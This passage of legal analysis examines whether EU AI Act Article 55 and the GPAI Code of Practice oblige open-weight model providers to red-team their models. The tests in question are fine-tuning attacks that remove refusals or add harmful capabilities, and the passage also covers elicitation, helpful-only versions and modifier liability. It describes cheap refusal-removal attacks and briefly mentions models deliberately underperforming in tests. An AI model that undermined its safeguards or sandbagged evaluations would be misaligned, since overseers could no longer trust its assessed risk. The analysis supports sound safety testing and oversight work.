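The wording of Article 55 leaves unclear whether adversarial testing must include malicious fine-tuning. The phrase "the model" slightly favours the narrow reading, since it most obviously means the model the provider released. But "adversarial" favours the broad reading, since an adversary who has the weights can change them, and researchers routinely describe fine-tuning as an attack.

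The context favours the broad reading. Point (b) of the same paragraph covers risks that stem from placing a model on the market, and the definition in Article 3(65) refers to the value chain. Article 56(2), on codes of practice, calls for risk measures that take account of how risks may emerge along that chain. These provisions are binding, unlike the recitals. In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court held that a recital has no binding legal force and cannot justify a departure from the provisions of a law.

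This affects both sides. The broad reading takes its most helpful phrase, "potential to remove guardrails", from recital 110, and the narrow reading takes its own, "new models", from recital 97. A court can still use recitals to clarify a provision whose wording is open. Recital 110 clarifies the definition of systemic risk, which is easily wide enough to include the removal of safeguards. Recital 97 gives the narrow reading only limited support, because it says that people may fine-tune a model into a new one, not that fine-tuning always produces one.

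The European Commission considers that not every modification or fine-tuning should count as creating a new model. Its guidance concerns who becomes a provider after changing somebody else's model, so it doesn't directly answer what the original provider must test. But it makes the narrow reading harder to defend. Removing refusals takes very little training, and if the resulting copy is still legally the same model, a provider can't exclude it from testing by calling it a different one.

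The Act's objectives include a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and EU courts tend to prefer interpretations that make a rule effective in practice. Experiments by Dombrowski and colleagues showed that testing with the refusals left in place can make a very capable model look almost as harmless as a weak one. If such testing were enough under Article 55 for an open-weight model, a provider could meet its duty to look for systemic risks with a test that was bound to miss an important one.

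The Act also aims to support innovation, and testing costs money. That aim could favour the narrow reading if the broad one placed a heavy burden on developers who give their models away. The size of the burden would depend on the test.

### Proportionality and fines

Under EU law, authorities may not impose a burden that goes further than necessary to achieve its purpose. Anti-refusal training is unlikely to fail that test. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a rough calculation is possible. Fine-tuning a model of one trillion parameters on 100 examples of 1,000 tokens each, five times over, would take about 3 × 10^18 FLOP:

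6 × 10^12 parameters × 500,000 tokens = 3 × 10^18

That is about one three-millionth of the computation at which the Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk. The provider also has to pay people to prepare the training and measure the results, but it has to measure dangerous capabilities anyway.

A provider that already has a helpful-only version may not need to do even this. If testing that version reveals the same capabilities, requiring the provider to attack the released model as well could be disproportionate. The broad reading is more convincing if it requires providers to find out what the model can do without its refusals than if it requires them to use a particular method.

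Training a model to gain harmful capabilities is more expensive because it takes specialist data and expert staff. Testers must also decide how much effort to put in, and the trained model may itself be dangerous to keep. A court could find such testing proportionate for a model close to having dangerous capabilities and still reject a general rule requiring it for all systemic-risk models.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. A provider facing such a fine can appeal to the principle of legal certainty, which requires laws to be clear enough for people to know their obligations. The Court held in *Könecke* (1984) that even a penalty outside criminal law needs "a clear and unambiguous legal basis". A provider fined only for omitting fine-tuning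 tests would point out that neither Article 55 nor any recital expressly requires them.

The argument is serious, but a rule written in general language can still support a fine. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), a competition case, the Court accepted that judges may clarify a rule gradually if the result was reasonably foreseeable when the company acted. Companies can be expected to take legal advice. A systemic-risk provider would struggle to claim that it had no warning about anti-refusal training, given recital 110, the published attacks and OpenAI's decision to test gpt-oss this way. The case for a fine would be much weaker if the provider had tested a helpful-only version and omitted only harmful-capability training.

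Legal certainty may therefore matter more to whether the Commission imposes a fine, and how large it is, than to what Article 55 means. The Commission could conclude that the duty includes testing with safeguards removed and still choose not to fine the first provider that interpreted it differently.

### What nobody has settled

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026, and no court has yet interpreted "adversarial testing of the model". The Commission can publish guidelines, but they do not bind the EU courts. A fined provider can challenge the fine in those courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Such a case could produce the first authoritative interpretation of the phrase.

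Even on the broad reading, neither the courts nor official guidance has settled whether testing a helpful-only version can always replace a fine-tuning attack on the released weights. The results may differ, for example if the provider added refusals in a way that also suppressed some knowledge. It is also unclear whether a provider can rely on published attacks on similar models instead of testing its own. Such attacks may be reasonable evidence that refusals are easy to remove, but they reveal little about what a new and more capable model can do without them.

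It is also unclear whether a provider must test its model again when researchers discover a much better attack after release. Recital 114 calls for continuous assessment, so the provider may have to. New tests could not change the copies already downloaded, but the provider and the authorities could learn how serious the danger is, and the provider could use the results to decide what to publish next.

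## What does the Code of Practice ask of signatories?

Companies that sign the Code accept more detailed testing duties than the Act imposes. They must test whether the safeguards they rely on withstand attack, and they must measure what likely misusers could do with the model. Either duty can lead the provider of an open-weight model to fine-tune it as a test. But the Code mentions fine-tuning only as an example, and a provider that doesn't rely on its model's refusals as a safeguard may not have to attack them.

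### What signing involves

Independent experts, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, wrote the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The Commission describes the Code as guidance that creates no new obligations, and it focuses its supervision of signatories on whether they follow the Code. A signatory could follow the Code and still break the AI Act, because the drafters state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

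The chapter contains ten commitments, down from 16 in the March 2025 draft. Measures spell out each commitment, and appendices and a glossary add detail. Before placing a systemic-risk model on the market, a signatory must identify its systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again.

Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they must define measurable tiers based at least partly on what the model can do. A model might reach a tier when it could guide a novice through a step that normally takes an expert.

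### Testing the safeguards

Appendix 3.3 of the Code requires signatories to assess how effective their safety mitigations are, "including under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". "Safety mitigations" is the Code's term for safeguards such as refusals and filters.

The more a provider relies on a safeguard to conclude that a risk is acceptable, the more thoroughly the safeguard has to be assessed. If a model could explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and the provider considers the risk acceptable only because the model refuses to do so, the refusals need extensive testing. If the model can explain no more about pathogens than a school textbook does, its refusals make little difference to the risk and a light test may be enough.

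Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques. They must also consider whether anyone has circumvented or disabled their safeguards, and how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. When the safeguard is an open-weight model's refusals, signatories must therefore consider three years of published fine-tuning attacks on similar models.

Nobody has settled how much testing a given degree of reliance calls for. The AI Office co-wrote a paper in *Science* on how to get useful evidence from evaluations without an excessive burden. In its announcement, *New paper in Science* (2026), the European Commission acknowledged that deciding how much testing is enough "is not straightforward".

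### Measuring the capabilities

Appendix 3.2 concerns elicitation, the technical work of bringing out a model's capabilities. Testers who make little effort can easily underestimate a model. To reduce this risk, signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques, "such as" giving the model tools or more computation per answer, improving the prompts and fine-tuning it. They must also guard against a model deliberately underperforming in tests.

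Under the appendix, signatories must also at least match "the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". Providers write these scenarios earlier in the process to describe how their models might contribute to serious harm.

For an open-weight model, those actors can include anyone able to fine-tune it. If an actor in the scenario could carry out a fine-tuning run costing a few hundred dollars, the provider has to find out what that actor could get from the model.

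This duty applies even if the provider doesn't rely on refusals. Under Appendix 3.4, the provider must also give its testers enough engineering support to find and fix refusals "which might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". For example, if a model scores 30% on a biology test because it declined half the questions, the score may understate its ability in biology.

The same experiment can provide evidence for both appendices. In tests like those of Dombrowski and colleagues, the compliance rate after anti-refusal training shows whether the safeguard held, and the accuracy of the answers shows what capabilities the safeguard had been blocking.

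### How binding are the words?

The glossary defines "including" as introducing items that are "the minimum required by the term referred to". Appendix 3.3 therefore requires testing under adversarial pressure. But the glossary doesn't define "e.g.", which in ordinary English introduces examples, and an "or" separates fine-tuning attacks from jailbreaking. Read literally, the appendix allows a provider to test its safeguards with jailbreaks alone.

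That reading makes sense for a hosted model but not for an open-weight one, because it omits an attack that anyone with the weights can carry out. The breadth and depth must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Signatories also accept that the commitments and measures should be interpreted in light of that purpose. A provider that relies heavily on refusals in an open-weight model would struggle to explain why a test without fine-tuning was suitable.

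The Commission has already published one example of this kind of interpretation, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which covers a different commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text, the purpose of the provision, proportionality and practical effectiveness. Applied to Appendix 3.3, this approach would favour fine-tuning tests wherever a provider relies on safeguards in published weights.

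The examples matter less in Appendix 3.2. "Such as" leaves the choice of technique open, but "at least" makes matching relevant misuse actors a minimum requirement. A provider need not fine-tune the model if it can reach the same level of capability by other means. But if fine-tuning would bring out considerably more capability than the provider's own methods did, the provider hasn't matched an attacker who can fine-tune. For an open-weight model, this is the firmer of the two grounds for requiring fine-tuning, even though the word "attack" doesn't appear in the appendix.

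Appendix 3.3 is also relevant to the dispute about the Act, because it treats fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking as two forms of adversarial pressure. The Code can't determine what Article 55 means, but the experts who wrote it evidently regarded fine-tuning as something an adversary does to a model, not only as a way of making a new one.

These arguments depend on the English wording. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web version with machine translations, the Code is officially published only in English. Courts therefore can't compare official language versions of the Code the way they can with the Act, whose language versions are all equally authentic.

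### Which versions count as the model

Under Article 55, lawyers can disagree about whether a copy with changed weights is still "the model". The Code's glossary gives signatories a broader definition, under which a model can have many versions, including some fine-tuned for different purposes and some with different safeguards. For risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced ones with "limited or no safety and/or security mitigations". A signatory therefore can't limit its assessment to the version it plans to publish.

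It is less clear whether the definition covers versions that third parties might make later. The definition does not expressly limit the term to the provider's own versions. But elsewhere the drafters refer to a helpful-only version "if it exists", which suggests they had existing versions in mind. On the more natural reading, the glossary requires a provider to include a version without safeguards if it has one, but does not by itself require the provider to create one. The duty to elicit the model's capabilities may still make that necessary.

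Appendix 1.3.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk for signatories to consider. One is "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", which resembles the phrase in recital 110 of the Act. Others are the way a model is released and the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse it. Because the list is about identifying risks, a provider could address it in a written analysis. The list makes the removal of safeguards hard to ignore, but it doesn't require providers to try removing them.

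### From test results to a decision

Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", again with fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking as examples. The provider must take its release strategy into account, so refusals that are good enough for a hosted model may be inadequate once the weights are public. This requirement applies to the safeguards themselves, but the provider must also explain to the AI Office how they meet it and what their limitations are. That would be hard without attacking them or studying attacks on very similar ones.

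The example mitigations include giving access in stages and not publishing the weights at first, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.

Measure 4.1 requires providers to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the testers did not elicit all of its capabilities, and that someone circumvents or disables the safeguards. With open weights, someone will almost certainly remove the safeguards. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that even the 32 companies and industry organisations that signed a statement in favour of open weights, including OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM, acknowledged that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

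Appendices 3.2 and 3.3 apply however wide the margin is, so a provider must still test. But a provider with better tests has less uncertainty to allow for and can justify a narrower margin.

Signatories may release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If they foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires them to ensure before release that the risks "are and will remain acceptable". The listed remedies include withdrawing or recalling the model, but neither would retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. An open-weight provider therefore has to consider what attackers may be able to do later with better methods and data. The Code doesn't specify how many years ahead the provider must look.

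The provider sets out its reasoning in a Model Report to the AI Office. Under Measure 7.3, the report must compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks when the model is "fully elicited (pursuant to Appendix 3.2)". It must also explain how the provider elicited the model and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a provider describes an open-weight model as fully elicited after trying only prompts, the AI Office can see that from the report and ask for a justification.

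The AI Office may not see the full report before the model is released, though. The report is normally due by the day the model goes on the market, but the AI Office can accept the full version up to 15 business days later from a signatory it considers to be acting in good faith. The signatory must provide an interim report without delay, which has to justify the release but need not contain the detailed test results. If the model's weights are open, those results could arrive three weeks after release, when the model can no longer be recalled.

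### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a new model. In one of its risk scenarios, someone with basic laboratory training uses the model to solve problems in producing a pathogen. The company decides that a score of 60% on a set of relevant troubleshooting tasks would make the risk unacceptable. It applies a safety margin of 10 percentage points, so it will publish only if the score stays below 50%. The scores in this example are invented.

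| Version tested | Score |
|---|---|
| Version for release, ordinary prompts | 3% |
| After anti-refusal training | 38% |
| The same, with web search, better prompts and several attempts | 46% |
| The same, after further training on biology papers | 53% |

The company first argues that the risk is acceptable because the model refuses to help. Because this argument depends entirely on the refusals, it triggers the most demanding form of testing under Appendix 3.3. The company fine-tunes the model on 100 examples of compliance, and the refusals disappear. The argument fails whether the model then scores 38% or 8%, because an inexpensive attack that anyone could repeat removed the safeguard. The company might still be able to offer the model as a hosted service, with filters and account checks that users can't remove.

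It then argues that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous even without refusals. Since this argument doesn't rely on refusals, Appendix 3.3 no longer gives the company much reason to attack them. But the low capability score is now the only justification for the release, so the elicitation duty in Appendix 3.2 becomes decisive. The company can't stop at 38% if the person in its scenario would also use web search and try several times. Under those conditions the model scores 46%, which is still below the limit.

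The company must also train the model on biology papers if the misuse actors in its scenarios could do so. A lone student with no machine learning experience might not be able to, but a small technical team could. If such a team is relevant, the score is 53% and the company can't publish the weights without changing something.

The company could argue that a margin of 5 points is enough after a stronger test, because part of the original 10 points allowed for under-elicitation. That would raise the limit to 55%. The Code leaves room for this argument, but a provider that narrowed its margin only after seeing an inconvenient score would have to defend the decision in its Model Report. It would be safer to set out in advance how the margin depends on the tests.

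The model might instead score poorly because the company filtered biology texts out of the training data or used unlearning to suppress what the model knew. The Code lists filtering training data as an example of a safety mitigation. The claim that the model is incapable would then depend on a mitigation, and Appendix 3.3 would again require a thorough test.

Anti-refusal training isn't enough for that test, because the model may comply with every request and still lack the knowledge to answer well. The tester has to try to restore the knowledge, for instance by fine-tuning the model on relevant texts or including them in the prompt. Jailbreak prompts alone would be a weak test, as Che and colleagues found with unlearning.

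### Can a helpful-only version replace an attack?

Evaluators who want to measure capability can often use a helpful-only version of the model instead of anti-refusal training. Appendix 3.4 requires that evaluation teams have access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if the provider has one. Using a helpful-only version is simpler than training a model to refuse and then undoing that training. It may also measure capability better, since anti-refusal training can damage the model's general ability.

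The helpful-only version must be a fair substitute, though. If the provider made it from an early checkpoint and then spent another month improving the release version's coding or scientific reasoning, the test would understate the risk. A helpful-only version also doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by training the model on new knowledge. If that kind of training is realistic in the provider's scenarios, testers still have to do it or find another way to estimate the result.

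Testing a model that never learned to refuse can't replace an attack when the aim is to test refusals, because it provides no evidence about how easily someone could train refusals out of a model that has them. A provider that relies on refusals has to test them in the version it will release.

The provider can avoid this by conceding that the refusals will fail. That seems sensible for most open-weight models, because published attacks leave little doubt about the outcome. The provider can then focus on what the model can do without refusals. In a recital to the Code, signatories recognise that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. If a helpful-only version performed far below the danger level even with good tools and prompts, further fine-tuning might be unnecessary.

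A provider might argue that its model's refusals reduce risk somewhat, perhaps because they discourage casual users who would never train a model themselves. The test can be lighter when the decision depends less on this claim. But the claim is weak if anyone can download uncensored copies soon after release, as has happened with many earlier models.

Providers that don't have a helpful-only version aren't specifically required to make one. They still have to prevent refusals from lowering the capability scores, and anti-refusal training is an obvious way to do that. For an open-weight model with potentially dangerous knowledge, someone will usually need to test a version that doesn't refuse.

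Signatories must normally have qualified independent evaluators test the model before release, as well as testing it themselves, and must give those evaluators adequate access, information and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and, if it exists, to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights gives evaluators the released model, but the company would need to arrange separate access to a helpful-only version kept on its servers.

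### Ways to avoid the tests

Signatories can reduce some duties by showing that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an already assessed model, which the Code calls a safe reference model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If Anthropic can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, it can use that result to support releasing the smaller models, provided it gives them similar protections.

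The new model must not raise materially different risk scenarios, and its scores on relevant benchmarks must not exceed the reference model's by more than a negligible amount. The two models must also have no known differences in features such as safeguards that would materially increase the risk. A hosted model protected by filters and account bans would therefore be a poor reference for an open-weight model, even if their benchmark scores were identical.

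An older open-weight model might be a better comparison. A reference model can be one that was on the market before July 2025, provided there are no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. But the signatory also needs enough information to assess it fully, and another company's published weights may not be sufficient without details of how the model was trained and protected.

A successful comparison exempts the signatory from obtaining independent external evaluation, giving outside evaluators access after release, updating the AI Office every six months, and publishing summaries of the Model Report. It doesn't expressly exempt the signatory from Appendices 3.2 and 3.3. But the signatory can reuse earlier results that are still appropriate, so thorough fine-tuning tests on one open-weight model might reduce the testing needed for a smaller one with similar training.

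A provider could also try to avoid fine-tuning by writing scenarios in which nobody has the skill to do it. If every misuse actor is a novice using a chat window, the provider's testing only has to match what a novice can achieve. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* observes that existing requirements leave providers considerable discretion over how to evaluate biological risks.

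The discretion is limited because scenarios must be appropriate in number and detail. The biological, chemical and cyber risks in Appendix 1.4 include making attacks easier to attempt and significantly increasing the harm that malicious actors could cause. Skilled actors are plainly relevant to the second of these. A novice can also use a copy of a model from which someone else has removed the refusals, so a realistic scenario for an open-weight model should include that removal even if the person causing harm has never trained a model.

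A provider could more easily justify leaving out harmful-capability training. It might reasonably think that few people have the data and expertise for it, and the Code doesn't specify the attacker's budget. In loss-of-control scenarios, there may be no human attacker. The duty to minimise under-elicitation still applies in those scenarios, but matching what misuse actors can do adds little to it.

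### Duties after publication

Commitment 6 of the Code requires signatories to protect a model against theft and unauthorised access until they publish its weights or securely delete them. A model is also exempt from this commitment if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model. A company that publishes the weights of a powerful model can therefore reduce what every signatory must do to secure its less capable models.

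The commitments on risk assessment and safety mitigations contain no similar exception. The drafters clearly considered what should happen when weights become public, and they ended only the security duties. It is therefore hard to argue that publication also ends a provider's duty to assess how others might misuse the model.

The Code also helps clarify whether a provider must test again when researchers find a much better attack, which the Act leaves unclear. Under Measure 7.6, signatories must update the Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The Code lists a major improvement in evaluation methods as an example. Signatories must then do a new full assessment, except for any earlier parts that are still appropriate. A better fine-tuning attack wouldn't trigger this if the provider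 had already assumed that the model has no effective refusals, but it could if the attack added dangerous capabilities that earlier tests had failed to bring out.

Further training can also make earlier tests out of date. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that three weeks of extra training had raised the model's coding and cyber defence scores before Mistral published the weights. Nolan (2026) described in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* how the company promotes it for these uses. Many of the skills needed to defend a network also help an attacker. If a signatory improves a systemic-risk model already on the market and the change undermines its earlier risk assessment, the signatory must complete a new one before making the improved version available.

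### Who has signed, and what others must do

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission's page about the Code, listed 21 signatories as of September 2026. Several of them publish open-weight models, including Mistral, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Cohere. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the part relevant to fine-tuning. The Code's testing provisions don't bind Meta, which develops Llama, or the main Chinese open-weight developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.AI and Moonshot AI (the developer of the Kimi models), because none of them were on the list.

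Signing has little effect on the many open-weight models below the systemic-risk threshold. The chairs of the drafting groups said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. If the Commission doesn't raise the computation threshold, tests designed for a handful of large companies may also become the benchmark for much smaller open-weight developers.

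Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign the Code (MLex, *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice*, 2025). TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, as objecting to "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The Commission maintains that the Code adds nothing to providers' obligations. If the Article 55 duty does not include fine-tuning tests, Meta's objection would have merit for at least those tests.

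Providers that don't sign the Code must still meet the Act's obligations. According to the European Commission, they must demonstrate compliance by "other adequate means" and report their measures to the AI Office. The Commission expects them to explain why these measures are sufficient, for instance through a gap analysis that compares the measures with the Code. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to evaluate their models, and will typically need to give more detail about modifications throughout a model's lifecycle.

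A non-signatory that had tested an open-weight model only with prompts would have to list fine-tuning as a gap or explain how it had otherwise covered the same risk. The gap wouldn't prove a breach, because only the Act is binding. But GovAI notes that the Code informs the Commission's assessment of providers that choose another approach, so the company would probably need a good explanation. Results from a helpful-only version, or evidence that the model falls far short of dangerous capability even after elicitation, would be much stronger than the argument that the company never signed.

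Under the transition period, models on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as Meta's 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, don't have to comply until 2 August 2027. Newer models must comply now. As of October 2026, Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights of its new Muse Wonder model, as Constantin reported in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (2026). If it does, and the model counts as a systemic-risk model, Meta will have to persuade the AI Office that its own approach to testing is adequate for weights that anyone can change.

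## Who is responsible once someone else changes the weights?

Someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model will almost never become a provider under the AI Act. The European Commission's test depends mainly on how much computation the change took, and removing refusals takes very little. That usually leaves the original provider as the only company with testing duties for the model. But the Act could leave some modifications uncovered, so the original provider doesn't necessarily have to test for changes other people might make.

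### When a modifier becomes a provider

Recital 97 of the Act recognizes that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when the person who did the fine-tuning becomes the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a downstream modifier, meaning someone other than the original provider who changes the model, becomes the provider of the result only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

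Modifiers who do not know that figure and cannot estimate it use a third of 10^25 FLOP instead if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it is any other general-purpose model. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet the criterion in 2025 and described it as primarily forward-looking.

The one-third figure was unchanged in mid-2026. In May, the official web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) showed no revision. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a legal update from the end of July, lists no change to the rule, although it dates the guidelines to 2026.

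Responsibility can also depend on who controls the weights. When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through an API, the host keeps the weights and might count as having made the change itself. Someone who downloads the weights controls that copy, so any change to it is clearly their own.

### How far below the threshold an attacker stays

By the Commission's rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, far more data than the published anti-refusal attacks needed, takes:

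6 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP

A third of 10^25 is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or some 800,000 times more.

| Data used to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model | Computation (FLOP) | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 4.2 × 10^16 | 1/80,000,000 |
| 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^18 | 1/800,000 |
| 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^20 | 1/8,000 |
| 100 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^22 | 1/80 |
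| 8 trillion tokens | 3.4 × 10^24 | Just over |

Model size makes little difference to this result. The number of parameters affects the compute for both the original training and the fine-tuning, so it cancels out, and the test is roughly whether the modifier used a third as many tokens as the developer did. Even harmful-capability training on a billion tokens of specialist text would fall far short of that, and editing the weights directly would use almost no compute.

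The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Commission doesn't say whether one modifier's successive changes are added together. Even if they are, an attacker would have to repeat the 10-million-token run about 800,000 times.

Because the criterion is only indicative, the European Commission could in principle treat a much smaller change as significant, such as removing the refusals from a model with detailed knowledge of pathogens, which might greatly change its systemic risk. But in its published answers to common questions, the Commission says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", by which it means exceeding the one-third threshold. According to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a newer AI Office document is less categorical, and obligations may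 shift with both the level of modification and operational control over the resulting system.

Even a much lower threshold would miss many of the people who remove safeguards, because a provider must supply the model commercially. Someone who keeps an uncensored copy for private use doesn't do that, and a hobbyist who uploads one for free may not either.

### What the modifier would have to do

Recital 109 limits a modifier's obligations to the modification. The European Commission takes this to mean that, under the general duties in Article 53, modifiers need only document their own changes, and that their copyright policy and summary of training content need only cover the data they added.

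The position under Article 55 is less clear. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the new provider's version is one too, so the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the additional duties, including adversarial testing. The guidelines do not explicitly limit those duties. In an earlier set of answers from 2024, the Commission said only that the duties "may be limited in similar ways". Such a limit would be awkward to apply to testing, because testers cannot attack a modification separately from the modified model.

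The original provider keeps its obligations. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that both the original provider and the company that changes the weights may need to comply.

### Hacker and Holweg's alternative

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, object to a test based on computation alone, because even a little fine-tuning can greatly change how a model behaves. They were responding to the Commission's consultation draft, but the final guidelines kept the one-third figure.

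They would keep the threshold and add "consequence scanning", a structured review of whom a change could harm and how. A modifier would become a provider by crossing the threshold or by creating a major new risk. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the review, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not. Removing refusals by changing the weights would typically count as a substantial modification, even if it took little computation. The modifier would take on the Article 55 duties only if the added risk was systemic.

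Hacker and Holweg argue by analogy with Article 25 of the EU AI Act, under which anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk AI system becomes its provider. The article doesn't mention general-purpose models, so a court would have to extend it to them. Hacker and Holweg accept that only the Court of Justice can settle whether it extends that far.

They also propose a tier between full provider duties and none. Anyone who substantially modifies a model would assess the risks before release, in proportion to the change, while anyone who makes minor modifications would analyse the consequences and keep records. The original provider and the modifier would run the same tests on both versions and compare the results. A voluntary repository of original models would help establish where a fault came from. Open weights make the comparison easier because anyone can keep a copy of the original.

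This approach would reach a company that sells an uncensored model to European customers. It would do little about an anonymous uploader and nothing about someone planning an attack, because an attacker has no reason to carry out a consequence scan.

### Must the original provider anticipate the change?

Orrick comes close to saying that the original provider must assess a modified model if nobody else will. It notes that the Commission doesn't say who is responsible for modifications below the threshold, and takes this to mean that compliance stays with the original provider, except when a licensee markets the modified model under its own name.

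But a gap in the law doesn't by itself create a duty for the original provider. Hacker and Holweg instead see a similar gap as a reason to extend the duties to whoever modifies the model. They imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. Unless that organisation counts as a provider, they argue, nobody has to evaluate the result, because the original provider didn't do the fine-tuning.

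Another practical objection is that the original provider can't document or test thousands of copies it has never seen. Orrick notes that modifiers have no duty under the Act to tell the provider what they have done.

However, a provider can test for a kind of change it knows will happen without seeing every copy. Testing the model once with its refusals removed would reveal much of what matters about every copy changed only in that way. Hacker and Holweg use similar economic reasoning to argue for regulating models that only write code. They say it is usually cheaper for one developer to act at the source than for a thousand companies to act downstream.

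The European Commission's justification for the threshold supports the inference better than the gap does. The Commission considers that when a modification uses more than a third of the original computation, the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee the change in systemic risk", and that this justifies giving the modifier Article 55 duties. This reasoning assumes that the original provider's risk assessment should cover other people's changes as far as the provider can foresee them, and the removal of refusals is among the easiest changes to foresee.

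In its 2024 answers, the European Commission also warned that people can more easily remove safeguards from open models, and that providers of systemic-risk models may therefore need to assess and mitigate the risks before release.

This argument is strong for anti-refusal training but much weaker for harmful-capability training. The Commission didn't say that providers can foresee every change below the threshold, and the amount of computation a change takes is a poor measure of how foreseeable it is. A team with unusual laboratory data could use a tiny fraction of the threshold to add a dangerous skill that the original provider had no reason to expect.

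### Does responsibility follow the person who made the change?

The opposite inference is that the law holds whoever modifies a model responsible for the consequences of the modification. Recital 109 supports this, and so does the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to write into national law by December 2026. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then makes it available, counts as a manufacturer. The directive covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data.

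Hacker and Holweg want the two laws to use the same definition of a substantial modification, so that anyone who becomes a new provider under one also becomes a new manufacturer under the other. In their account, liability depends on causation. If only the modified version produces the harmful output, the modifier alone is liable. If the original version also produces it in a statistically significant number of cases, the original provider is liable. If the provider and the modifier both contributed to the harm, they may be liable together.

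Refusals complicate that comparison. Suppose the original model declines to explain how to make a toxin, but a copy gives full instructions after an hour of training to remove its refusals. Comparing the outputs would place the blame on the modifier, although nearly all the knowledge came from the original model. But Hacker and Holweg recognise that developers can be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable alteration and misuse, so the original provider might still be held responsible.

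The duty to pay for harm and the duty to test for it can fall on different people. A company that makes safes may have to test them against drills without being liable for every burglary. The Commission's guidelines concern only the AI Act and expressly don't apply to liability law. A provider also has to assess an open-weight model before publishing it, when no downstream modifier exists yet. So even if a modifier later bears all the liability, the original provider still has to look for foreseeable risks before release.

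The inference is stronger for very large modifications. If a company retrains a model using half as much computation as the original training, the Commission expects that company to assess the new systemic risk, and it would make little sense to require the original provider to predict the outcome.

### What a licence can change

A developer can forbid misuse, or the removal of safeguards, in the model's licence. Doing so could disqualify the developer from the Act's open-source exemption, which is available only for models without systemic risk. However, the European Commission accepts proportionate, non-discriminatory safety terms that restrict use in areas where the model would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on using the model to develop weapons fits that description better than a ban on removing refusals, which restricts modification itself.

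Licence terms are most useful against identifiable businesses. Orrick suggests requiring licensees to report their modifications, allow audits, supply documentation and reimburse fines that result from their breaches. The licence can also state that anyone who releases a modified version under their own name becomes its provider. The original provider will struggle to enforce such terms against someone who downloads the weights anonymously to remove the model's refusals.

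A provider also can't use a licence to pass its Article 55 duties to users, because those duties come from the Act. It can't use one to leave the systemic-risk category either, since the Commission doesn't accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for leaving. A clause against removing the model's refusals may even count against a provider that didn't test for such removal, because the clause shows that the provider foresaw it.

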